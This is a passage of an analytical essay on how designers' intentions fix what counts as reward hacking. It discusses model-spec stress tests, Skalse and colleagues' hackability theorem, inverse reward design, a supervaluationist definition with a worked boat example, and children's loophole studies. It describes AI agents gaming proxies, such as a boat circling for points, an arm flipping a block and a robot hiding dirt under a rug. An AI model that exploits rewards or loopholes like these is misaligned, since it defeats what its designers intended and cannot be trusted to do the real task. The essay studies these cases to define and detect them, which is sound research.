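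Disagreement also doesn't prove that a question has no answer. David Brink, in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015), gives the example of an old regulation on toxic substances. Its drafters may have been wrong about which substances were toxic, but courts should still apply it to whatever is toxic, which is a matter of chemistry and biology. If two designers tell a laboratory robot to avoid toxic solvents and then disagree about whether a particular solvent is toxic, one of them is wrong.

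Brink thinks that "equal protection" works in much the same way, and that later courts can understand it better than earlier ones did. Whether this is right depends on whether questions about equality have correct answers, as questions about toxicity do. If they don't, an instruction to be fair may have no settled content where its designers disagree about what is fair. If they do, a system instructed to be fair must meet a standard that its designers may have misunderstood.

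### How often written rules conflict

Several companies now describe the behaviour they want in long documents, called constitutions or model specifications, and use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests that such documents handle badly. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants to tell the company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. This produced over 410,000 requests, which they narrowed to about 300,000 reasonably distinct ones.

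Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value in a request, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, described a range of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The researchers then used that scale to score all twelve models' answers automatically. For a request $x$ that sets value $v_1$ against value $v_2$, the researchers defined disagreement as

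$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v),$$

where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$ and SD is the standard deviation. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

These totals alone are weak evidence of defects in any document, because different companies want different things. A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative, since OpenAI trained them all to follow one published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five models under test, judged whether the answers complied with it. The judges flagged all five answers as non-compliant or unclear for 1.1% of 1,000 randomly chosen requests and for 5.1% of 1,000 requests where the five models disagreed sharply. If five models try quite different approaches and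 none passes, it may be that no approach would. The models might also have been badly trained, but some of the cases look like real conflicts in the specification. It required models to assume that users had good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information, and a model that received a risky but plausible research question could hardly do both.

The judges often disagreed too. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted it because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it unreliable. The specification required factual accuracy but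 left open whether an omission could violate that requirement.

Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to provoke conflicts, so their figures don't show how often ordinary users run into them. A study by He and colleagues used real conversations instead. It turned the principles in Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 56 rules and asked five openly available language models whether replies complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85%. However, with five models, at least one can dissent often even if each dissents rarely. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of all cases, since $1 - 0.87^5 \approx 0.5$.

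The people who propose the rules can also disagree with one another. He et al. describe an Anthropic project in which about 1,000 American adults suggested and voted on principles for an AI system. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations. Another was that developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

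He and colleagues then tried to reduce the disagreement by borrowing from law. Telling all the judges to read a rule in the same way, for instance narrowly or broadly, usually helped. Rewriting the rules helped more. For this they had one model apply 12 different methods of legal interpretation, and measured how evenly its verdicts split. If a share $p$ of the verdicts are "compliant", the measure is

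$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they divide equally. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The revision only required them not to promote or condone it. Average disagreement over 5,000 conversations fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

Most of the seven people who compared the two wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But a soup recipe neither condones nor discourages cruelty, so it meets the revised rule and arguably breaks the original. Whoever wrote the original surely didn't want to reject soup recipes, but may still have wanted a model to object when a user praises cruelty, and the revision drops that duty. He et al. acknowledge that making judgements consistent doesn't guarantee that they match what the rule-maker intended.

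### What developers say about their own documents

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 principles with a much longer constitution that gives reasons for most of its guidance. The company accepts that the document leaves many questions open, expects parts of it to look mistaken later, and plans to keep revising it. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judging by its wording, its explanations, and Claude's understanding of the company's broader intentions.

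This resembles Dworkin's own theory of interpretation, in which a good reading presents a text or practice as the best example of its kind that it can be. The approach is sensible for a document with several authors, but the most coherent reading may be one that none of them had in mind. If Claude finds such a reading and Anthropic accepts it, Anthropic has got what it asked for, though it would be odd to say it intended that reading from the start.

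OpenAI also periodically revises its Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's firmest rules rank above those of the businesses that build on its models, and those rank above users' requests. The Spec tells models to respect the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. The ranking can't settle conflicts between rules of equal rank, but the versions from late 2025 tell a model to default to inaction when two of the highest rules conflict. This tie-breaker can settle what the model should do even if OpenAI's staff disagree about which rule matters more. A model that followed it would be doing as they instructed, even if none of them wanted inaction in that case.

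### Correcting the program or correcting the description

Designers who see a surprising result often change something, and what they change can show how they regarded it. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, illustrates this with a program for finding greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 12 and 18 it is 6. The program $P$ agrees with this definition if

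$$\forall x, y, z \; \big(P(x,y,z) \rightarrow \mathrm{Gcd}(x,y,z)\big),$$

which means that whenever the program returns $z$ for the inputs $x$ and $y$, $z$ is their greatest common divisor.

A programmer may adopt the definition of the greatest common divisor as a specification. If the program then returns 3 for 12 and 18 instead of 6, the programmer should fix the program. But someone else might find the program on a piece of paper, run it a few times and guess that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition would then be a theory of what the program does, and an output of 3 would refute that theory. The definition is the same in both cases, as the shopping list was for Anscombe's shopper and detective.

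Turner adds that many specifications begin as theories. Software developers interview clients, form a hypothesis about what they need, and revise it when the clients object. Once the hypothesis is stable, the developers adopt it as the standard for the finished program. Turner uses Wittgenstein's phrase for this step, saying that an empirical claim is "hardened into a rule".

A reward function acts as a specification in training, because the algorithm changes the agent to fit it. It is also the designers' theory of what will produce the behaviour they want. The designers who rewarded a robot arm for the height of a red block's bottom face had in effect predicted that the arm would learn to stack the block. The arm flipped the block over instead, so the prediction was wrong. If the designers write a better reward and still want a stack, they have corrected their theory without changing their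 goal.

When designers revise the goal itself, it is harder to tell whether they now want something different or have only described the same goal better. Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot that piled up loose papers stop asking for tidy desks and ask for desks on which people can still find things. They may have wanted this all along and described it poorly as "tidy", or they may have wanted tidy desks and changed their minds. Turner's test is to look at what people hold fixed when two things fail to match. It works for the reward because the goal stays fixed, but if the goal also changes, there may be nothing left to compare it with except what the designers remember wanting.

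Designers usually refine a reward by trial and error while their aim stays fixed. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched reinforcement learning experts write a reward, train an agent and adjust the reward until the agent performed well. The experts tended to produce rewards that suited the learning algorithm they were testing with. They also tended to score each action by how good it seemed on its own, although the agent maximises the total reward. A small bonus for being near the goal may seem harmless, for example, but an agent can collect it repeatedly instead of finishing. These are mistakes about how to achieve an aim, and the experts could recognise them because the measure of success had not changed.

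### Criteria that form during grading

People revise the measure of success in other work too. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals who use language models in their jobs, in *Who Validates the Validators?* The participants used a tool called EvalGen to write automatic checks on a model's output. They marked sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that agreed with their marks. The standard task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

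The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of them while grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require this of only most entities. Another wasn't sure whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

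Some of the trouble came from poor communication rather than indecision. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore anything in a hashtag, and another meant that it should extract the name and drop the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which tested for the hashtag character, so it suited only the second. But Shankar and colleagues note that the first participant had refined the criterion only after grading several outputs, so even here it is hard to say how much that participant had already decided.

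The study was small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers gave them. People with no stake in a set of tweets may have had no intentions about hashtags beforehand, and might hold firmer views about their own products. One participant gave some outputs bad grades just to be consistent with earlier grades, so the grades didn't always reflect what people wanted.

Later work has found similar changes without settling how to explain them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users revised their criteria after reviewing outputs, but some themes became less common, possibly because the examples had narrowed people's attention. The study raises the question of whether participants were developing their criteria or reacting to the outputs they happened to see, in which case a different batch might have led them to different criteria.

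Designers of newer tools expect users' criteria to drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, criticises systems that make users state all their criteria in advance. It adds that noticing criteria in examples isn't enough, because the criteria must also combine into rules that score every case. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the AI judge fixed and audits the written specification it receives. Both papers treat the standard as something that may need improvement. This makes practical sense, but a standard that improves with use was presumably not complete in anyone's mind beforehand.

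### Finding an intention or making one

When designers look at a surprising result and say "That isn't what we meant", they may be reporting an intention they already had or forming one on the spot. The philosopher Crispin Wright defends a position between these in "On Making Up One's Mind" (1987). He argues that when a person sincerely says what they intend, their saying so helps to settle what they intend, if they understand their words, are paying attention and aren't deceiving themselves. Their opinion about the length of a table doesn't help to settle its length, because the table has its length whatever they think. A statement of intention has this authority by default, and loses it if the person's other words and actions make better sense on the assumption that they're wrong.

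This would explain why the protest in Wittgenstein's dice example is true. The person making it is sincere, and nothing else they have said or done counts against it.

If designers could settle what they had intended just by saying so afterward, they could turn any failure into a success. OpenAI's researchers could have watched their boat circle in the lagoon and announced that they had only ever wanted a high score. Behavior would count as reward hacking only if the designers objected to it, so their intent could not serve as a standard for judging the behavior.

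Wright's conditions rule out the crudest version of this, because they require the announcement to be sincere and to concern what the researchers wanted when they trained the agent. The researchers had put the game in a set of racing benchmarks, which is strong evidence that they wanted the agent to race.

The conditions give much less protection where the earlier evidence fits either answer. The designers of the cleaning robot could sincerely say that they had never wanted piles of paper, or that piles were the sort of thing they had in mind, and their previous words and actions might not contradict either statement. On Wright's account, whichever they say then has a good claim to be true. Convenience can then influence the answer. A company about to release a model has a reason to find that the model's odd behaviour was acceptable all along. Even without such a reason, two of Shankar and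 colleagues' participants wanted to loosen a criterion after seeing how often the model broke it.

Wright's account is also about individuals. I have special authority over my own intentions, but not over my colleagues'. When a spokesperson says that a company never meant its model to do something, they are inferring their colleagues' intentions from ordinary evidence, such as documents and conversations, and may be mistaken. Anthropic had no first-person authority when it called its model's way around the airline's rules legitimate, because another company had written the benchmark.

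A group can instead give someone the power to decide what its rules will mean. In Congress, Madison opposed the first national bank because he thought the Constitution gave Congress no power to create one. As president, he signed a bill for a second bank because he thought the nation had settled the question by accepting the first for two decades. According to Teuber, Madison expected practice to settle the meaning of unclear passages. He could therefore sign the bill without pretending that the framers had approved of banks.

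The framers of the US Constitution met in secret and chose not to publish a record of their debates. He et al. note that the process they examined for writing AI rules leaves nothing comparable to the records that legislatures keep. An AI company could instead be open about its decisions and record its verdicts on sample cases before it trains a model. Those verdicts would limit convenient reinterpretation and make it easier to catch designers who had changed the standard, at least in cases similar to those recorded.

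## Defining reward hacking when there is no single true reward

Mathematical work on reward hacking usually assumes a single, complete true reward function and studies when a proxy will diverge from it. It rarely considers designers who disagree or change their minds. Assuming a single true reward makes exact results possible. Most of the definitions still work without that assumption, but what counts as reward hacking then depends on which interpretations of the designers' intent we allow.

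### Hackable pairs

The standard formal definition comes from Skalse and colleagues (2022), and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it "canonical". Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under reward function $R$. Given an environment and a set of policies, a proxy reward $\tilde R$ and a true reward $R$ form a hackable pair if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

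$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi') < J_R(\pi).$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair on a set of policies if some change of policy within the set raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable. The rewards in an unhackable pair need not agree completely, because one may rank two policies equally where the other prefers one.

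Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference between hackable and unhackable proxies with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that values all rooms equally when their true values differ can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

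Training on a hackable pair won't necessarily produce a hack, because the definition requires only that a harmful change exist. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict test because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through, but they concede that it may be too strict. The test counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find them. For example, a dishwashing robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

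### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent has at least two actions and can reach every state. The reward depends only on the current state and action, and policies may be random but depend only on the current state. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every other policy with close enough action probabilities.

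Under these conditions, if two reward functions are unhackable and non-trivial on the set, they are equivalent on it. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. So the only useful proxy that is completely safe to optimise is one that already ranks every policy as the true reward does. (The paper's abstract says that one of the two rewards must be constant, which overlooks equivalent pairs.)

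The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often a policy does things. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the number of times policy $\pi$ can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$, with less weight on later occasions. Then

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and each reward function as an arrow. The reward ranks policies by how far they lie in the arrow's direction. Let $u$ be the proxy's arrow and $v$ the true reward's arrow, both scaled to length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. (We leave out any part of an arrow that makes no difference between policies.) Now take a small step in the direction $u - v$. The proxy return changes in proportion to

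$$u \cdot (u - v) = 1 - \cos\theta,$$

and the true return changes in proportion to

$$v \cdot (u - v) = \cos\theta - 1.$$

If the arrows point in different directions, the first number is positive and the second is negative, so the step is a hack. The step is possible because the set is open, which means small changes to a policy's action probabilities can move its visit counts slightly in any available direction. If the arrows point the same way, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

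Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best proxy score still contains an open set. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward, some other non-trivial reward is unhackable with respect to it without being equivalent. One can find it by gradually rotating the reward vector until two policies tie, and stopping before any pair reverses order.

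*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equally, so two non-trivial rewards that aren't equivalent must rank the policies in opposite orders. The paper also rederives the main theorem from a broader theory, which also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

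### Where the true reward comes from

The theorem does not depend on what makes $R$ the true reward. The definition is symmetric, so a hackable pair remains hackable if we swap the labels "proxy" and "true". We can prove mathematically that two rewards conflict, but we need some other reason to say which of them is mistaken.

Skalse and colleagues consider that the true reward may describe a narrow task, such as washing dishes, or people's broad values. They point out that if we treat the narrow reward as a proxy for the broad one, the two will invariably be hackable. A robot could then do exactly what its designers wanted on the task and still count as hacking, because we would be judging it against their values as a whole.

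In an experiment, the researcher can settle the matter by decree. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated floor of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor rewarded every square that didn't look dirty, while the true reward counted only dirt delivered to the bin. An agent trained on the sensor reached a proxy score of 23 and delivered nothing. Osei also proved that over any episode,

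$$\text{gain in proxy} = \text{dirt delivered} + \text{dirt covered or abandoned},$$

so the amount of dirt covered or abandoned measures the gap between proxy and true reward exactly. But this works because Osei decided that dirt under a rug doesn't count as clean. Someone tidying up ten minutes before guests arrive might take a different view.

Other researchers accept that the agent can't see the true reward and try to infer it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as its definition. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on terrain that has only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't mention, and might drive into it if it followed the reward literally.

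Their method assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she gave to different kinds of terrain, and $w$ a candidate for the weights she truly wants. Let $\tilde\phi$ describe the terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment. The probability of the candidate is then

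$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $P(w)$ is its probability beforehand, and $\beta$ reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

No route in training crosses lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor $Z(w)$. A candidate with a severe penalty for lava explains Alice's choice as well as one with no penalty. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, and if it plans for the worst candidate it considers likely, it goes around the lava. In simulations, robots using this method avoided lava reliably when they could recognise the types of terrain, but did worse when they relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava. The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar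 pot of gold.

This is a sensible way to handle cases nobody foresaw, but it assumes a true reward with a definite weight on lava, even though Alice never thought about lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later paper on the method, assumes that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as too complex to write down exactly, and models it as a random variable because the agent doesn't know it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* equates a user's intent with the true reward. These papers all assume that a true reward exists and that the difficulty is finding it or writing it down.

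### Not knowing, and having nothing to know

With lava the assumption does little harm, since Alice surely wants her robot back. But suppose the robot could save four seconds by crossing a shallow puddle, which would leave its wheels muddy. Alice has never considered whether the time saved is worth the mud, and the robot might think it equally likely that she would mind and that she wouldn't. If she has a settled preference, the robot is merely ignorant of it and could find out by asking her. If she has none, neither hypothesis is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend asking follow-up questions, but her answer would then create the preference that the robot was trying to discover.

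The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* draws a similar distinction between two kinds of borderline case. We may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index, so his case is borderline only relative to one method. A case is absolutely borderline if no method could settle it. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition of vagueness fits designers well. He called a proposition vague if there are possible situations for which it is uncertain whether the speaker, had they considered them, would have said the proposition excluded or allowed them. The uncertainty must come from the speaker's unsettled habits of language, not from the listener's ignorance.

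Some philosophers, called epistemicists, deny that there are any such cases. They hold that "bald" and "heap" have exact boundaries which we can't discover. An epistemicist could say that Alice's intention includes an exact exchange rate between mud and seconds, and would not object in principle to inferring it as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) say that much research on teaching AI systems people's preferences relies on this view, because it assumes that the preferences have a precise structure that can be learned. They distinguish *normative uncertainty*, where an agent has yet to learn some feature of its environment, from *normative indeterminacy*, where no prior standard or consensus exists. More data can reduce uncertainty, but they think indeterminacy requires developers to deliberate with the people a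 system affects.

People can also be too quick to say that a question has no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking where a snake's tail begins. The tail begins where the rib cage ends, though the question sounds unanswerable. Designers' notes and test cases may likewise settle a question about intent that looks open.

### A definition with several interpretations

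Supervaluationism, a standard treatment of vagueness, offers a way to define reward hacking without a single true reward. The classic statement is the philosopher Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Fine invents a predicate, "nice", with an incomplete rule. Numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. The rule doesn't cover 14, so we could count 14 as nice or not nice without contradicting it. On Fine's account, a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible way of making the language completely precise, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither.

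To apply this to reward hacking, we replace the true reward with the set of admissible interpretations of what the designers want, each written out as a complete reward function. Take any change of policy that raises the expected proxy return:

- It is a *definite hack* if it lowers expected value under every admissible interpretation.
- It is *not a hack* if it lowers expected value under none of them.
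- It is *indeterminate* whether it is a hack if it lowers expected value under some but not others.

If only one interpretation is admissible, a definite hack is exactly the kind of change that makes a pair of reward functions hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Dobbe and colleagues come closest to this proposal, since they apply theories of vagueness to the specification of AI systems, but they don't define reward hacking this way. The definition proposed here also makes precise the rough test, suggested by Fuller's discussion of the park, of checking a strategy against every plausible statement of what the designers wanted.

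The following example uses invented numbers. A boat can follow one of three policies, and there are three admissible interpretations of what its designers want.

| | A: finish fast | B: finish, with detours for points | C: circle for points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Interpretation 1: mostly speed | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Interpretation 2: points, provided the boat finishes | 6 | 10 | 0 |
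| Interpretation 3: some of each | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Moving from A to C raises the proxy from 60 to 100 and lowers the value under all three interpretations, so it is a definite hack. We can say this without deciding how much the designers cared about speed. Moving from A to B raises the proxy to 80, but it lowers the value from 10 to 7 under the first interpretation and raises it under the other two, so it is indeterminate whether this move is a hack. Two engineers using different acceptable interpretations could disagree about it without either being wrong about what the designers wanted.

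Although it is indeterminate whether A or B is better, every interpretation ranks one above the other, so by Fine's rule it is false that they are equally good. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. The blob is neither definitely pink nor definitely red, but it is still false that it is both. Fine calls such links between borderline statements penumbral connections. The designers therefore can't treat the choice between A and B as unimportant just because their intention doesn't settle it.

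### Why not average the interpretations?

A natural alternative is to give each interpretation a probability and compare averages, but the result depends on the scale of each interpretation. With equal weights, A averages about 7.7 and B about 8.7, so moving from A to B looks like an improvement. If we multiply all the values in the first interpretation by 10, it still ranks the policies in the same order, but A now averages about 37.7 and B about 29.7, so the same move looks like a hack. We might have evidence about an interpretation's scale and probability if one of them were correct, but it is hard to see what such evidence could be if none is.

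Planning for the worst case has a related problem. In the table, A's lowest value is 6 and B's is 7, so a cautious planner would choose B. Adding 10 to every value in the second and third interpretations doesn't change how any interpretation ranks the options, but it raises A's lowest value to 10 while B's stays at 7, so the planner switches to A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They note that rewards are relative, so a cautious planner needs a reference point, and they compared several ways of choosing one.

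The definition of a definite hack uses only how each interpretation ranks the policies, so changes of scale don't affect it. But it can't be used to choose between A and B. Somebody still has to decide how the boat should race, and the definition only makes clear that the designers' intent doesn't determine that decision.

If a change lowers the value under every interpretation, it also lowers every weighted average of them. A proxy that is such an average therefore has no definite hacks, even if it doesn't match any single interpretation. Under the conditions of the theorem, and with finitely many interpretations, these averages are essentially the only proxies with this protection. The exception is when the interpretations are so opposed that no change is worse under all of them, in which case no proxy can have a definite hack. This follows from Gordan's theorem, a result about linear inequalities.

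A reward model trained on pooled ratings is, ideally, an average of this kind. Each contractor may find an answer that scores higher than another but is worse by that contractor's standards. If the model averages their standards exactly, however, no higher-scoring answer can be worse by every contractor's standards. With several interpretations, a proxy can therefore be safe from definite hacks under much weaker conditions than Skalse and colleagues require, but this safety guarantees only that a change that raises the proxy reward is an improvement under at least one interpretation.

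If the averaged proxy isn't equivalent to any of the interpretations, the theorem implies that it is hackable under all of them. By Fine's rule, it is then true that the proxy is hackable, although no particular change of policy is definitely a hack. Critics of supervaluationism object to this pattern in other cases. For example, the theory implies that there is a day on which a person stops being a child, but that no particular day is definitely that day. The pattern seems less strange for reward hacking, which is more like a case where the members of a committee all agree that a report contains a mistake but each points to a different page.

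### An interpretation on which only points matter

If we add a fourth interpretation to the boat example, on which only points matter, A, B and C have the values 6, 8 and 10 under it. Moving from A to C now raises the value under one interpretation, so it changes from a definite hack to an indeterminate case. Moving from B to C also becomes indeterminate. An observer who accepted the fourth interpretation could therefore say that nothing had definitely gone wrong when the boat circled the lagoon on fire.

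The values in the fourth interpretation are the proxy scores divided by 10, so any change that raises the proxy also raises the value under this interpretation. If we admit any interpretation equivalent to the proxy, no change can be a definite hack, even if it lowers the value under every other interpretation. Whether the lagoon case is a definite hack therefore depends on whether we can exclude the fourth interpretation. OpenAI included the game in a set of racing benchmarks, which is evidence against that interpretation, but this leaves open whether such facts can exclude every deviant interpretation.

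The new definition takes the set of admissible interpretations as given, much as Skalse and colleagues take the true reward as given. Fine likewise leaves "admissible" officially undefined. But this assumption is considerably weaker than assuming a single true reward. To count the boat's circling as reward hacking, we need to exclude only the interpretations on which circling is at least as good as racing. We don't need to know exactly how many points the designers would have traded for a second of speed, and they may never have had a view about that.

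### A vague boundary

One objection is that the boundary of the set of reward functions is itself vague. A mailing-list *primer on vagueness* reports general agreement that supervaluationism only moves the problem, because it is also vague which ways of sharpening a word are acceptable. Similarly, some interpretations clearly fit what the designers wanted and others clearly don't, but there may be no exact boundary between them. Expecting an exact set of reward functions may therefore be as unrealistic as expecting a single exact one.

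How much this matters depends on the case. Suppose we also admit mixtures of the first and fourth interpretations, with the fourth getting a share $m$ of the weight. Then A is worth $10 - 4m$ and C is worth $10m$, so moving from A to C lowers the value if $m < 5/7$, or about 71%. The move is a definite hack whether the largest admissible share is 20% or 40%, but if that limit could be either 60% or 80%, it is unclear whether the move is a definite hack.

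We could treat the vague boundary like the vague intention, by considering every admissible place to draw it and asking whether the verdict is always the same. Fine allows this repetition. But the range of admissible boundaries may be vague too, and adding more layers never produces a sharp line that everyone must accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about twilight, which separates day from night but has no clear beginning. Several philosophers reply that these higher levels of vagueness are an illusion. Even if they are real, people who can't say when twilight begins know that noon is in the day. The objection shows that the definition can't sort every change of policy into one of three categories, but it doesn't cast doubt on the clear cases.

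A vague boundary around the set of acceptable interpretations causes more trouble when someone has a stake in where it is drawn. Adding an interpretation to the set can make a definite hack indeterminate, but never the reverse. A company that wants to avoid admitting that its model hacked a reward therefore only has to get its own reading of the designers' intent accepted as one of the interpretations, not as the best one.

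## How far people and models agree about what was intended

If almost any interpretation of a designer's intent were admissible, people who see the same behaviour should often disagree about whether it violates that intent. Few researchers have set out to test this, but several lines of research bear on it. Psychologists have studied how people judge someone who follows the wording of a request but not its meaning. AI researchers have asked language models what users wanted, and have compared different judges' verdicts on the same suspected hacks. Observers mostly agree about clear cases, but much less about where the clear cases end.

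### Children's loopholes

Avni's mother says that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor, so Avni piles her toys on the bed. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) use this story to illustrate what they call loophole behaviour in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*. Avni understands what her mother wants but wants neither to do it nor to refuse outright, so she acts on another possible reading of the words.

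To find out how common loopholes are among children, Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 parents in the United States about 425 children aged 3 to 18. Given two short stories, 93% of the parents correctly identified the loophole in one and 91% the plain refusal in the other. They reported that 45% of the children currently used loopholes and another 15% had done so in the past. One child who was told to do some reading read a single sentence, and another who was told to stop jumping on a couch moved to a different couch. On average the behaviour began at age 5 or 6, peaked at 7 or 8 and faded at 9 or 10, although these ages come from only 62 children who had already stopped.

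In a second study, 55 adults each read nine stories in which a child obeyed, refused or found a loophole, and rated from 0 to 3 how much trouble the child would get into. Loopholes scored about 0.65 points lower than refusals, and the adults also expected parents to be less upset and more amused by them. A pilot study with 20 children aged 4 to 10 found the same difference for trouble. One of the older children explained that the girl in the story was "doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant".

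*Learning Loopholes*, a later set of four studies with 733 participants, also found that the behaviour appears at around age 5 or 6. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, the four-year-olds expected a loophole to cause as much trouble as ignoring the parent, while children aged 5 to 8 expected it to cause less. The pilot had found a difference even in its younger half, but that half included only ten children. BOLD reports that when researchers asked fifty children aged 5 to 9 to invent sneaky ways around a request, the older ones came up with more.

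*Loopholes*, a 2025 journal paper by Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, concludes that people reliably distinguish loopholes from both obedience and refusal. It also finds that people use loopholes most often with equals and superiors, and that they expect others to use them mainly when the two sides want different things and refusing would have bad consequences.

Recognizing Avni's pile of toys as a loophole requires some idea of what her mother wanted, so these results are evidence that people share such ideas. But the studies compare average ratings, and a gap of 0.65 points could appear even if many participants thought some loopholes were as bad as refusals. The researchers also wrote the stories so that the speaker's meaning would be obvious, so the results are weak evidence about requests whose meaning is unclear.

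### How bad a loophole is

People who agree about what a speaker meant may still disagree about how much it matters. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, asked 360 adults to rate stories from 0 to 10. In one, a housemate tells Omar not to bounce his basketball in the kitchen, and he starts bouncing it in the living room. In stories like this, participants expected a loophole to cause about 1.1 points less trouble than a refusal but 4.3 points more than obeying, so they didn't think following the literal words was enough.

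Other stories involved a moral wrong. In one, Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch, and when a friend tells him to put it back, he does, then takes a different one. In these stories participants expected about as much trouble for the loophole as for a refusal, and no longer found it funny. When another 150 adults compared the two directly, they didn't judge the moral loopholes worse than refusals.

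People's verdicts also depend on how the question is worded. Parece and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Hannikainen and colleagues in which people considered acts that broke the spirit of a law but not its letter blameworthy, yet said that they complied with the law. When an act broke only the letter, people said that it violated the law but didn't blame the person. Two people could therefore agree about what a lawmaker wanted and still give opposite verdicts if one was asked about wrongdoing and the other about the rule. Similarly, researchers who ask whether a model "cheated" may get different answers from those who ask whether it broke its instructions.

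### Asking language models what the user meant

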